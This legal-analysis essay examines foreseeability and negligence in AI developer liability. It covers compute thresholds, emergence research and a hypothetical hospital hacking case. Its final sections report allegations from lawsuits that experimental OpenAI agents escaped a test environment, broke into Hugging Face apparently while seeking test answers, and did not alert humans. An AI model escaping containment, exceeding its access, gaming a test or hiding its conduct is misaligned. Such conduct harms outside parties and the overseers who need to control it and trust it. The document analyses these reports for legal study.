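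California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers can already register. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law much like the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

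A developer can calculate before training whether a model will cross these thresholds. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the EU threshold and just under the American one. The California and New York laws also count later training, including reinforcement learning, so another 2 × 10²⁵ operations of post-training would bring the model within both laws.

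Crossing a computing threshold doesn't show that a model has any particular ability. The jump in arithmetic that Wei and colleagues reported came at 2 × 10²² operations, one five-hundredth of the EU threshold. The thresholds mainly identify the few companies building the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter wrote that they expected its rules to cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

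A model below the training-compute threshold can still be dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks. The thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a finished model, although the models AISI tested got further through simulated attacks when they could use more of it. A developer whose model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train could not reasonably treat that figure as evidence that the model was unable to break into a hospital's computer systems.

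*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls such thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises governments to be ready to replace the metric itself. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by January 1, 2027.

### What the American laws mean by "foreseeable"

Both American definitions of catastrophic risk begin with the words "a foreseeable and material risk". The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) are almost identical. The risk must be that the developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model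 doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

Neither law defines "foreseeable" or gives a minimum probability. In both, the word describes the risk of a disaster, so a developer could foresee the risk even if it could not predict which model would first have the necessary ability. An earlier version of the RAISE Act was narrower because it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A 1% chance of a disaster can be foreseeable even though few people would call the disaster probable.

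The EU's AI Act uses similar language. Its definition of systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety and security, among other things. The definition doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

The hospital break-in would probably not count as a catastrophe under the American laws. It injured several patients, but the threshold is more than 50. The $500 million loss in the earlier example would be only half the financial minimum, even if all of it were property damage. The intruder may also have supervised the model too closely for the attack to fall within the second category. But a model that can break into one hospital might be able to attack hundreds at once, so the developer might still have had to consider a catastrophic risk before releasing it.

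The patients could also cite the legislature's reasons for passing SB 53. One of the bill's findings lists "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among the dangers of advanced models, which is evidence that the general danger was public knowledge by September 2025. The corresponding finding in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, mentions catastrophic risks but leaves out the examples. Both legislatures found that safety depends partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. These findings explain the laws' purpose but do not themselves impose a duty of care.

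### Capability tiers and forecasts in the EU Code

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories must divide the main risks, such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, into tiers defined by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the model has not reached. Signatories must then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether they judge its risks acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

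The Code lets each company word its own tiers. METR has published a template whose cyberattack example places a model in the unacceptable tier once it can carry out attacks of a given sophistication without human help. This measure is close to all-or-nothing, since a model that gets halfway through every attack might not reach the tier.

The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. Signatories can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. An August 2025 version of METR's template includes a section for these estimates (METR, 2025).

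Such an estimate could be important evidence in a negligence case. Suppose the hospital developer had written in January that it expected a model capable of complete break-ins within six to 18 months, and then released the model in September. It could hardly argue that the ability came without warning. If it had predicted three years and given good reasons, the estimate would support its claim that the ability was a surprise. A wrong forecast isn't necessarily careless, since AISI's specialists also underestimated how fast these abilities would improve. But even a reasonable forecast would not explain why the developer failed to test the finished model.

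Under the Code, companies should also keep up with the best available methods. It defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice", a definition that METR (2025) repeats in a later template. Signatories accept that they will often have to work at that level unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk, which fifty failed break-in attempts would not do.

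### Real-world effects in company rules

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also had their own safety frameworks in place by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Many of the thresholds in these frameworks describe what a person could do with the model's help. For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help novices (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) create known threats.

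In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating either complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of important software flaws. The hospital developer's model might qualify, depending partly on how well the hospital had protected its network.

These thresholds are closer to actual injury than a count of operations, but they are harder to measure. OpenAI can't ask novices to make a biological weapon, so it has to use substitutes, such as written questions and harmless laboratory problems, and judge what the results imply. A company may therefore define its threshold by complete success but have only partial evidence about whether a model has reached it.

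In February 2025, OpenAI published a system card (a safety report that accompanies a release) for its research assistant, deep research. It warned that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats", and it expected models to gain this ability in the near future. In July 2025 it applied its "High" safeguards to ChatGPT agent, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive proof that the model could give novices that much help.

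In a lawsuit over a biological attack, injured people would cite the February warning as evidence that OpenAI had foreseen the danger. OpenAI could answer that it had acted out of caution before the evidence was clear, and could cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI help were no more likely to complete the central tasks. The warning would be strong evidence of foreseeability but weak evidence of factual cause, because a company can reasonably fear that a model will help an attacker even if the model turns out to make no difference.

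Other companies also act before they are certain. Google DeepMind's framework provides for an alert threshold below the dangerous level of capability. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A developer that adopts rules like these accepts that it can foresee a danger before any model has fully demonstrated it.

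### Why pre-training loss is not a harm threshold

None of these rules treats a model as dangerous because its pre-training loss has fallen below a certain figure, though loss has had a smaller role in deciding when to test. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests for dangerous abilities each time a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, and Anthropic gave loss on a test set as one way to track it.

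The American laws do not explain why they leave out loss, but SB 53's instructions for revising its definitions suggest some reasons. The agency must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the calculation is and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can forecast loss before training, but the figure depends on the text used to measure it and on how the model divides that text into tokens. An outsider would need access to the model and an agreed set of text to check the figure. Pre-training loss also does not reflect abilities gained through reinforcement learning, whereas the laws at least count the computing power used for it.

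A bigger problem is that nobody has established which level of a model's loss corresponds to which injury. Even if researchers found a loss threshold for simulated break-ins, as Du and colleagues did for exam questions, it might not hold for another company's model or for the same model after more post-training.

OpenAI's Pachocki nevertheless proposed using perplexity, which is derived from loss, to set agreed limits on AI progress. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing a limit. Like the count of operations used in a computing threshold, perplexity is a single number that developers can forecast, but it also reflects improvements in training methods.

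Anthropic's Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a finished model capable. In the figures he discussed, GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had a loss of 0.902, but o3 scored higher on the capability index. If developers had agreed to stop for a safety review when a model's loss fell below 0.89, GPT-4.5 would have needed a review and o3 would not. Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since they could improve their models that way without reaching the limit.

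Developers could still use Pachocki's yardstick to decide when to run tests, much as Anthropic used effective compute. An unusually large fall in loss would be a sign that old test results might no longer apply. But a developer that stayed within the limit would still need other evidence that its model could not complete a break-in.

### What thresholds can prove in a negligence case

Breaking a safety law can be enough to prove negligence, a rule called negligence per se. Under § 14 of the Restatement, a defendant is negligent if it violates a statute without a good excuse, the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident, and the victim belongs to the group it was meant to protect. States differ on how much weight they give a violation, and some treat it only as evidence of negligence.

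The purpose of the statute can decide a claim, as it did in the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874). A shipowner carried sheep without the pens the law required, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but their owner lost the claim because the law was meant to stop animals from spreading disease. The hospital developer could similarly argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act are meant to prevent catastrophes and do not cover an attack that injures several patients.

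The two laws don't give injured people a new right to sue. In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The RAISE Act expressly creates no private right of action, and it lets developers argue that someone else, such as the intruder, was responsible. But both laws preserve existing duties and remedies, so the patients could still bring an ordinary negligence claim. It is uncertain whether they could rely on a violation as negligence per se, because courts disagree about how to treat statutes that only the government can enforce.

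Crossing a computing threshold makes a developer subject to the law's requirements, such as publishing a report, but is not itself a violation. If the hospital developer had failed to publish a report, the patients would still have to show that this failure contributed to their injuries.

Staying below a legal threshold is not a complete defense to negligence. Under Section 16 of the Restatement, compliance with a statute is evidence of care, but a jury can still decide that a reasonable company would have done more. A developer might comply with every reporting rule and still be negligent if it skipped a $50 test that would have revealed the danger.

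Courts generally admit a company's own rules as evidence but don't treat them as the legal standard of care. If breaking an internal rule automatically proved negligence, careful companies would have a reason to write weaker rules. But SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set and assess capability thresholds, and the state can penalize them for failing to follow it. Large developers are those that train frontier models and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

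This would help the patients if the developer had promised to test every new model on simulated break-ins and then released one without that test. The promise would show that the developer recognized the danger and considered the test practical. The patients would still have to prove that the test would have revealed the ability and that the developer could then have prevented the attack.

Suppose instead that the developer did test the model, and its framework required extra safeguards once a model completed 50% of the simulated break-ins. If the model completed 20%, the developer would have followed its rules, but a jury could find the 50% threshold too high. If the model completed 60% and the developer added safeguards that stopped most misuse, a jury could find that it had been careful even though this intruder got through. In both cases, the jury would have to compare the remaining risk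 with the burden of adding more safeguards.

The laws leave developers a lot of freedom in setting these thresholds. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules. But a company can choose a threshold that its next model is unlikely to reach. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, so a good result would not necessarily mean that its thresholds were strict enough.

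Ramakrishnan wants regulation to go further, and would have government bodies or neutral experts make sure that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt. He argues that lawsuits alone can't achieve this because they give developers a reason not to look for risks. Congress may also change the American rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a September draft would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. The bill's effect on a case like the patients' would depend on whether the final text also displaced ordinary state negligence law.

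## Does the research help plaintiffs or defendants?

The research on emergence helps whichever side can combine it with test records. Wei, Schaeffer and forecasting researchers describe how abilities tend to grow across families of models. A jury has to decide what one developer should have done about one model, so it needs to know what that developer tested, how it scored the results and what it did next.

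Each side can take two arguments from the research. A defendant can say that abilities appear suddenly, or that developers could not tell from smoothly falling loss which tasks a model would complete. A plaintiff can say that graded metrics showed signs of the abilities in advance, or that developers knew new models were unpredictable, which made unpredictability itself the foreseeable risk. American courts let a party plead inconsistent alternatives, so the hospital's patients could make both of the plaintiff's arguments.

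### The defence that abilities jump

The developer's expert would cite Wei and colleagues and say that nobody could have predicted the larger model's success by extending the smaller models' scores. If the tests counted only complete break-ins, the expert is right, because the smaller models all scored zero and extending those scores predicts zero for the larger model too.

The expert's conclusion that nobody could have known about the danger is too strong. Even if abilities appear suddenly, the developer could have tested the finished model.

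For this argument to work, the developer would have to show a jump in its own models, because a jump in three-digit addition is little evidence about break-ins. It would need enough attempts to distinguish a low success rate from zero, and the jump would have to remain when the same runs were scored by steps completed. It would also have to explain why testing the finished model would not have helped. Its staff's beliefs at the time would also matter. If they had written to each other that the next model would probably succeed, the developer could not use a published paper to show that the success was a surprise.

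### The defence that loss reveals nothing about particular tasks

This argument has better scientific support. A developer can forecast pre-training loss well, but studies of individual benchmarks have found that scores on many of them follow loss irregularly or not at all. The developer could truthfully tell the jury that its loss fell exactly as planned and that it could not predict from this how the model would perform in hospitals.

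The patients can agree, because their complaint is that the developer should have run its break-in test on the larger model, not that it should have inferred the ability from a loss curve.

The argument is stronger when a plaintiff complains about a test that nobody thought to run. Suppose a developer can list 200 tasks that might injure someone if a model learned to do them, and a good test for each costs $1 million to build. Testing for all of them would cost $200 million. If the loss curve can't show which tasks the model is close to learning, the developer has to choose which to test for, and a jury might forgive it for leaving out the 150th task on the list. The jury would be less forgiving if the developer left out network break-ins, which security experts and legislators had singled out and for which the developer already had a simulation.

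The developer needs evidence of how it chose its tests, preferably a dated list with reasons. A plaintiff could also use the developer's public statements against it. For example, a plaintiff suing OpenAI would quote Pachocki's perplexity proposal. OpenAI could reply that he was proposing a measure of general progress, and that nobody at the company had claimed perplexity could predict a break-in.

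### The claim that graded metrics gave warning

The patients' expert would cite the 2023 paper on metrics by Schaeffer and colleagues, rescore the old runs by steps completed, and show the jury a graph of rising scores. The graph is evidence, but how much it proves depends on how often partial scores rise and the next model still fails, which the paper doesn't measure.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose, as before, that a successful attack would cost $500 million, a $4 million precaution would prevent it, and there is a 10% chance that somebody would use a capable model to attack a hospital. Before looking at partial scores, a careful expert estimates a 5% chance that the next model can complete a break-in. The chance of a successful attack is then 0.5% and the expected loss is $2.5 million. That is less than the precaution would cost, so skipping it isn't careless.

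Now the expert learns that partial scores have been rising. Suppose scores rise like this in 90% of the cases in which the next model goes on to succeed. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

chance of success = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × f)

Here f is the share of cases in which scores rise but the next model fails anyway.

| Share of failures that also followed rising scores (f) | Chance that the next model can succeed | Expected loss | Is it careless to skip the $4 million precaution? |
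|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 13.6% | $6.8 million | Yes |
| 80% | 5.6% | $2.8 million | No |

Given the same rise in partial progress, the developer is therefore careless if false alarms are fairly rare, but the calculation hardly changes if they are common. Nobody has measured the false alarm rate, f, for network attacks across many models. AISI's tests include a case in which completion soon followed partial progress. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, however, novices with AI help got further on many steps but completed the central tasks no more often than novices without it.

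The patients would also need to show that the developer recorded the steps, or that any careful developer would have. That may be easy, because a simulation usually keeps a log of what the model did, and counting the steps in it takes little work. It would be harder to show that completing the early steps is closely related to completing the later ones.

### The claim that unpredictability was the foreseeable risk

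The patients could instead accept everything the developer says about jumps, and argue that it knew each new model might be able to do things nobody expected but released one anyway. Abungu makes a similar argument. The patients wouldn't need a curve of any kind, and their argument wouldn't depend on which side is right about emergence.

A developer's knowledge that new models can have unexpected abilities does not by itself show negligence. The same argument could be made against every developer, for every new model and every injury, including injuries that follow years of careful testing. Similarly, a surgeon knows that any operation can go wrong in ways nobody expects, but an injured patient still has to show what the surgeon did wrong.

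The patients would also have to identify a known danger and a precaution that works even when nobody knows what a model can do, such as testing the finished model or releasing it first to a small group of trusted customers. They would then have to prove that the precaution would have prevented the harm, and the numbers can weaken their case on this point.

Suppose the released model completes 1% of simulated break-ins, and that a careful developer would have made 50 attempts. Those attempts would have had about a 40% chance of producing at least one success. That falls short of what a plaintiff in a civil case normally has to show, which is that the injury more likely than not would have been avoided if the defendant had been careful. The developer would have needed to make 69 attempts for the chance of a success to exceed 50%. If the model completes 10% of break-ins, 50 attempts would almost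 certainly have revealed the ability.

Partial scores could save the claim. Even if all 50 attempts had failed, the scores might have shown that the new model got much further than the old ones, and a careful developer would then have kept testing. Patients who based their case on unpredictability might therefore still need a graded metric to prove factual cause.

Lawyers disagree about how such claims will go. *美, 해킹 등 AI 사고 소송 활발...사전 예측 여부 관건* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of New York Times reporting, says that legal experts expect foreseeability to be a main test, and that negligence may be hard to prove where even the developer didn't expect what its AI did. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns companies that jurors may instead treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable sign of inadequate safeguards. Both could be right, since a judge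 who reads the legal test strictly may dismiss a claim that a jury would have accepted.

### The hospital case with rising partial scores

Suppose the developer ran three smaller models through its 20-step simulation, 50 times each. On average, the models completed two, four and eight steps respectively, and no run completed all 20. The developer then released a fourth, larger model without running the simulation on it.

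The patients' claim about graded metrics fits this record well. In the developer's own logs, the average number of steps completed doubled from each model to the next before the release. But the developer could argue that its models had been improving only on the easy steps. If every step were equally hard and the first failure ended the run, a model that averages eight steps should finish about 12% of the time, or six runs in 50. The chance of seeing no finished runs would be well under 1%, so some particular step was probably stopping the third model.

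The patients would then ask for the results step by step. If the third model had repeatedly reached the same step and failed there, perhaps because it needed an administrator's password, the developer knew which ability to check in the fourth. The difficulty of that step helps explain why the developer couldn't forecast success, but not why it failed to test for that ability.

Because the developer on these facts had direct evidence about the task, it would gain little by arguing that the model's loss was uninformative. The patients have little reason to stress unpredictability, and they might confuse the jury by arguing both that the records gave clear warning and that nobody could learn anything from them. The patients should win on breach, but they would still have to prove factual cause.

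### The hospital case with no warning

Now suppose the tests were good and showed no upward trend. The developer used many different simulated networks, gave each model plenty of computing power, switched off the safety filters, let skilled people help and scored every run by steps completed. All three smaller models averaged about two steps out of 20.

What it did with the fourth model then decides most of the case:

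| Argument | The developer released the fourth model untested | The developer tested the fourth model just as well and found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities jump | True of these models, but no excuse for skipping the test | Strong, because the test of the finished model gave no warning either |
| Loss revealed nothing about break-ins | True, but the developer already knew to test for them | True, and consistent with its other evidence |
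| Graded metrics gave warning | Fails for the smaller models | Fails |
| Unpredictability was the foreseeable risk | The patients' best argument | Weak, unless they can name another precaution |

If the fourth model went untested, the facts fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence under both a graded metric and an all-or-nothing one. The developer could still lose for failing to test the larger model. It would do better to argue that, after three flat results, a careful person would have thought a sudden success very unlikely. That argument could succeed if the precaution was expensive, but not easily if it was a cheap run of a simulation the developer already owned.

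If the developer tested the fourth model thoroughly, the patients would have to show some other fault, such as ignoring reports of misuse after release or failing to take ordinary precautions like watching for customers who ask for help with break-ins. Otherwise they would probably lose, even though the model helped a criminal injure them. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the general problem that negligence may not be an adequate way to deal with the harm AI agents do to outsiders if reasonable care can't remove the risk.

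### Reaching a jury without proof of breach

Injured people may never see records as clear as these. Ramakrishnan proposes that courts help some of them by bringing into negligence a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which would change what they have to prove. If the brakes of a new car fail on its first drive, the driver can ask a jury to infer that the car was defective without identifying the faulty part. Negligence law already allows something similar in simple accidents. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street, and the court treated the accident itself as evidence of carelessness.

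Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a plaintiff could reach the jury without further evidence of breach if the model behaved in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, such as theft or assault. The plaintiff could also do so if the model clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect.

The hospital's patients could try both, but the developer would object that its model only did what the intruder asked. The patients could answer this better if the developer had advertised that its model refuses such requests, because people would have been entitled to expect a refusal and the model's cooperation would look like a failure. The doctrine fits better when a model attacks someone without being asked.

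The choice of metric would still matter, but for the developer's defense rather than the patients' case. The patients could reach the jury without any test records, and the developer would then use its own records to show that it had been careful. It might well win if it had tested the fourth model thoroughly and found nothing alarming, but without tests it would have little evidence of care. Either way, the patients would have to prove that the model contributed to their injuries, and the developer could argue that the intruder's crime broke the chain of causation.

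Ramakrishnan would also extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries when a model behaves much like a serious wrongdoer. That might help the hospital, which lost income, because courts in negligence cases usually award compensation for physical injury and property damage but are much more reluctant to award it for purely financial losses.

He defends negligence only with qualifications, mainly because he worries that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks and publishing what they find. Society depends heavily on those developers to discover the new and poorly understood risks of advanced AI. He calls liability after the fact, used alone, "in certain respects perverse".

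Ramakrishnan's own doctrine should reduce the problem somewhat, because a developer that avoided testing would have no evidence in court to rebut the inference of carelessness. But a developer might still fear damaging test results more than a lack of evidence. Ramakrishnan doesn't think judges or legislators can solve this by adjusting liability rules, so he also calls for regulation.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, describe the same incentive for public statements. The companies that warn most honestly about their products create the most evidence that they foresaw the danger, so the two expect company lawyers to press for less candour. They also describe the opposing view that these companies may escape the worst liability because they spoke about dangers often and worked to reduce them. In a negligence case, a warning mainly helps to prove foreseeability, so a company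 that warned the public is much better placed if it also adopted safeguards, which help to disprove breach.

### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability would make most of the argument about metrics unnecessary. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must pay if the animal hurts someone, even if the owner took precautions. The court doesn't have to decide whether a careful owner would have predicted the escape.

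Under strict liability, whether the developer was liable to the hospital's patients would no longer depend on what it knew, how it tested or what its precautions cost. This would change the outcome most when thorough tests gave no warning, because the developer would then bear a loss that would probably fall on the patients under negligence.

Strict liability can also make testing worthwhile where negligence doesn't. In the earlier example, a test would reveal a 3% chance of a $500 million attack, and $4 million of safeguards would stop half of such attacks. Under negligence, the developer expected to save money by skipping the test, because it would then have only a 20% chance of losing in court. Under strict liability, it must pay for every attack, so skipping the test costs an expected $15 million, while the safeguards and the remaining attacks together cost an expected $11.5 million.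 The developer therefore has a reason to look for the best available forecast, whether graded or all-or-nothing.

That calculation assumes the developer can pay. A company with $50 million has much less reason to worry about the difference between a $100 million disaster and a $10 billion one. It also assumes that injured people can trace the harm to the model. If investigating the model would help them do that, a developer might still prefer not to investigate.

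A model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm caused by a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over any 12 months. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that the model acted on its own or unexpectedly. The parties could still dispute whether the model and the harm met the bill's definitions.

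The developer in the hospital case therefore could not plead emergence as a defence, so it would argue that the bill did not cover the case. The bill would not apply if the model took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, however capable it was. With far fewer than 500 people injured, the patients would have to argue that disabling one hospital significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The 12-month rule could help them if many criminals had used the model, since attacks on 100 hospitals with five serious injuries at each would reach 500.

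Foreseeability would still matter for developers that publish their models' parameters, because the bill would hold them liable for five years for "reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from later uses and modified versions. Such a developer could still call an expert to testify that nobody could have predicted the ability, and the same four arguments would apply.

Kahn warns that strict liability might not work, could hold back open-source AI, and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it accounts better for benefits to other people. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model does but receives only part of the benefit, so it might withhold a model that would do the public more good than harm.

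### What plaintiffs allege about the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged this in August. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face concluded that the models were apparently looking for answers to the test and had accessed five customer datasets.

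The attack led to several lawsuits. Florida had already sued OpenAI over other alleged harms, and its suit is the only one of these four that includes negligence:

| Plaintiff | Date (2026) | Defendants | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida's attorney general | June | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Negligence, product liability, deceptive practices, misrepresentation and public nuisance |
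| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | 29 September | OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on California's computer-crime law |
| Four advocacy groups | 12 November | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition |
| California's attorney general | 16 November | OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance |

OpenAI has acknowledged the break-in, but the complaint's account of what the company knew is the plaintiffs' allegation, not a court's finding.

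LASST has to prove more than foreseeability, because California's computer-crime law covers someone who "knowingly" gets into a computer system without permission or causes that to happen. It isn't enough that OpenAI should have known. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control without proper safeguards.

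Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out the dates in LASST's complaint, which matter to that claim. LASST alleges that agents had reached the internet by 26 May, that OpenAI took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that the attack followed on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI understood by 5 July what its agents had done, those events were a warning much like the rising partial scores in the hospital case. If it had noticed only a technical fault, the earlier events are better evidence of poor monitoring than of knowledge.

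LASST also relies on the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to LASST's complaint, lawmakers passed the law after warnings that AI could act outside human control. The law removes that defence, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew. LASST points to signs that some agents recognised their conduct was out of bounds and did not alert any human. A court would have to decide whether an agent's reasoning can count as its developer's knowledge, which is a different question from whether the developer could have predicted an ability.

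LASST is seeking a court order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, but not damages. It bases its right to sue on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public about the attack. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The four advocacy groups rely on the general unpredictability of AI systems. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, they allege that the five companies know their systems don't consistently act as intended and know of no reliable way to control them. They quote the companies' leaders at length, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly.

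Such statements are good evidence that the companies recognised a broad danger, but they would be much weaker evidence in a negligence case about one injury. An estimate about the future of AI doesn't give the probability of harm from a particular model or identify a precaution the company failed to take. The groups also allege that OpenAI did not discover the Hugging Face attack until days after it happened. LASST and the law firm Gerstein Harrow are involved in both suits, and OpenAI might quote that allegation against the claim that it acted knowingly. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI knew its agents were escaping even if it didn't yet know whom they had attacked.

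### California's complaint

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes the most direct claim about foreseeability. His office argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI had warned of AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years, deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while experimenting, and ignored obvious signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office also accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring.

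California also alleges that OpenAI is well aware its models "do not behave predictably". Bonta nevertheless called the attack the "predictable result" of a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). The two statements are consistent if the state means that anyone could see that running the agents without adequate containment might cause harm, even though nobody could predict what they would do next. This is the argument from known unpredictability with the missing specifics added, namely the danger, the earlier warnings and the precaution.

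Research on emergence would be of limited use to OpenAI against that version. The state's case, as Smalley describes it, is about control. Because OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, it would have trouble arguing that it didn't expect them to have any. It could argue more plausibly that nobody foresaw the models using that ability to leave the test. The jury in a negligence case would then look at the earlier escapes rather than a curve of benchmark scores.

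California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. In a negligence case, dozens of earlier incidents could show that another was likely, provided they resembled the one that caused the injury. An incident in which an agent briefly exceeded its permissions inside OpenAI's network would be weaker evidence than one in which an agent reached an outside company.

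But California is suing under its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not for negligence. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second covers interference with rights that a community shares. So the state doesn't have to prove duty, breach and an injury to a particular person, as the hospital's patients would. A ruling in its favour wouldn't settle what a developer must foresee in an injury case, though evidence from the suit could help later plaintiffs.

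California is asking the court to end the alleged practices, make the defendants return improperly obtained money and surrender profits, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. An order restricting how OpenAI tests models would matter far more to a company of its size. *Open AI hit with lawsuit in California over Hugging Face rogue agent* (Farrell, 2026) reports that Bonta expects such attacks to grow in scope and frequency without outside pressure.

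OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". It also pointed to the technical report it published, the independent report it commissioned and the safeguards it has since strengthened. The first point could hurt OpenAI in a negligence case, because if every major developer had identified the problem before July, the danger was foreseeable. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, following common industry practice is not a complete defence.

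### Where negligence is actually at issue

Florida's suit is more likely to produce a ruling on foreseeability in negligence, although it isn't about a network attack. The Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists two counts of negligence among the state's claims, which concern mass shootings, suicides and children's dependence on ChatGPT. Florida also alleges that OpenAI and Altman misrepresented what their systems could do.

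The Florida Attorney General's Office claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes its other allegations "upon information and belief", the usual legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet confirm. To prove what OpenAI privately knew, the office would need the company's documents and witnesses. The exchange of evidence before trial may matter more to the negligence counts than any published study of emergence.

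California courts are also handling private lawsuits over ChatGPT. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge agreed to coordinate a group of them as complex cases. OpenAI supported coordination, and some plaintiffs opposed it. The order does not address whether OpenAI foresaw the injuries.
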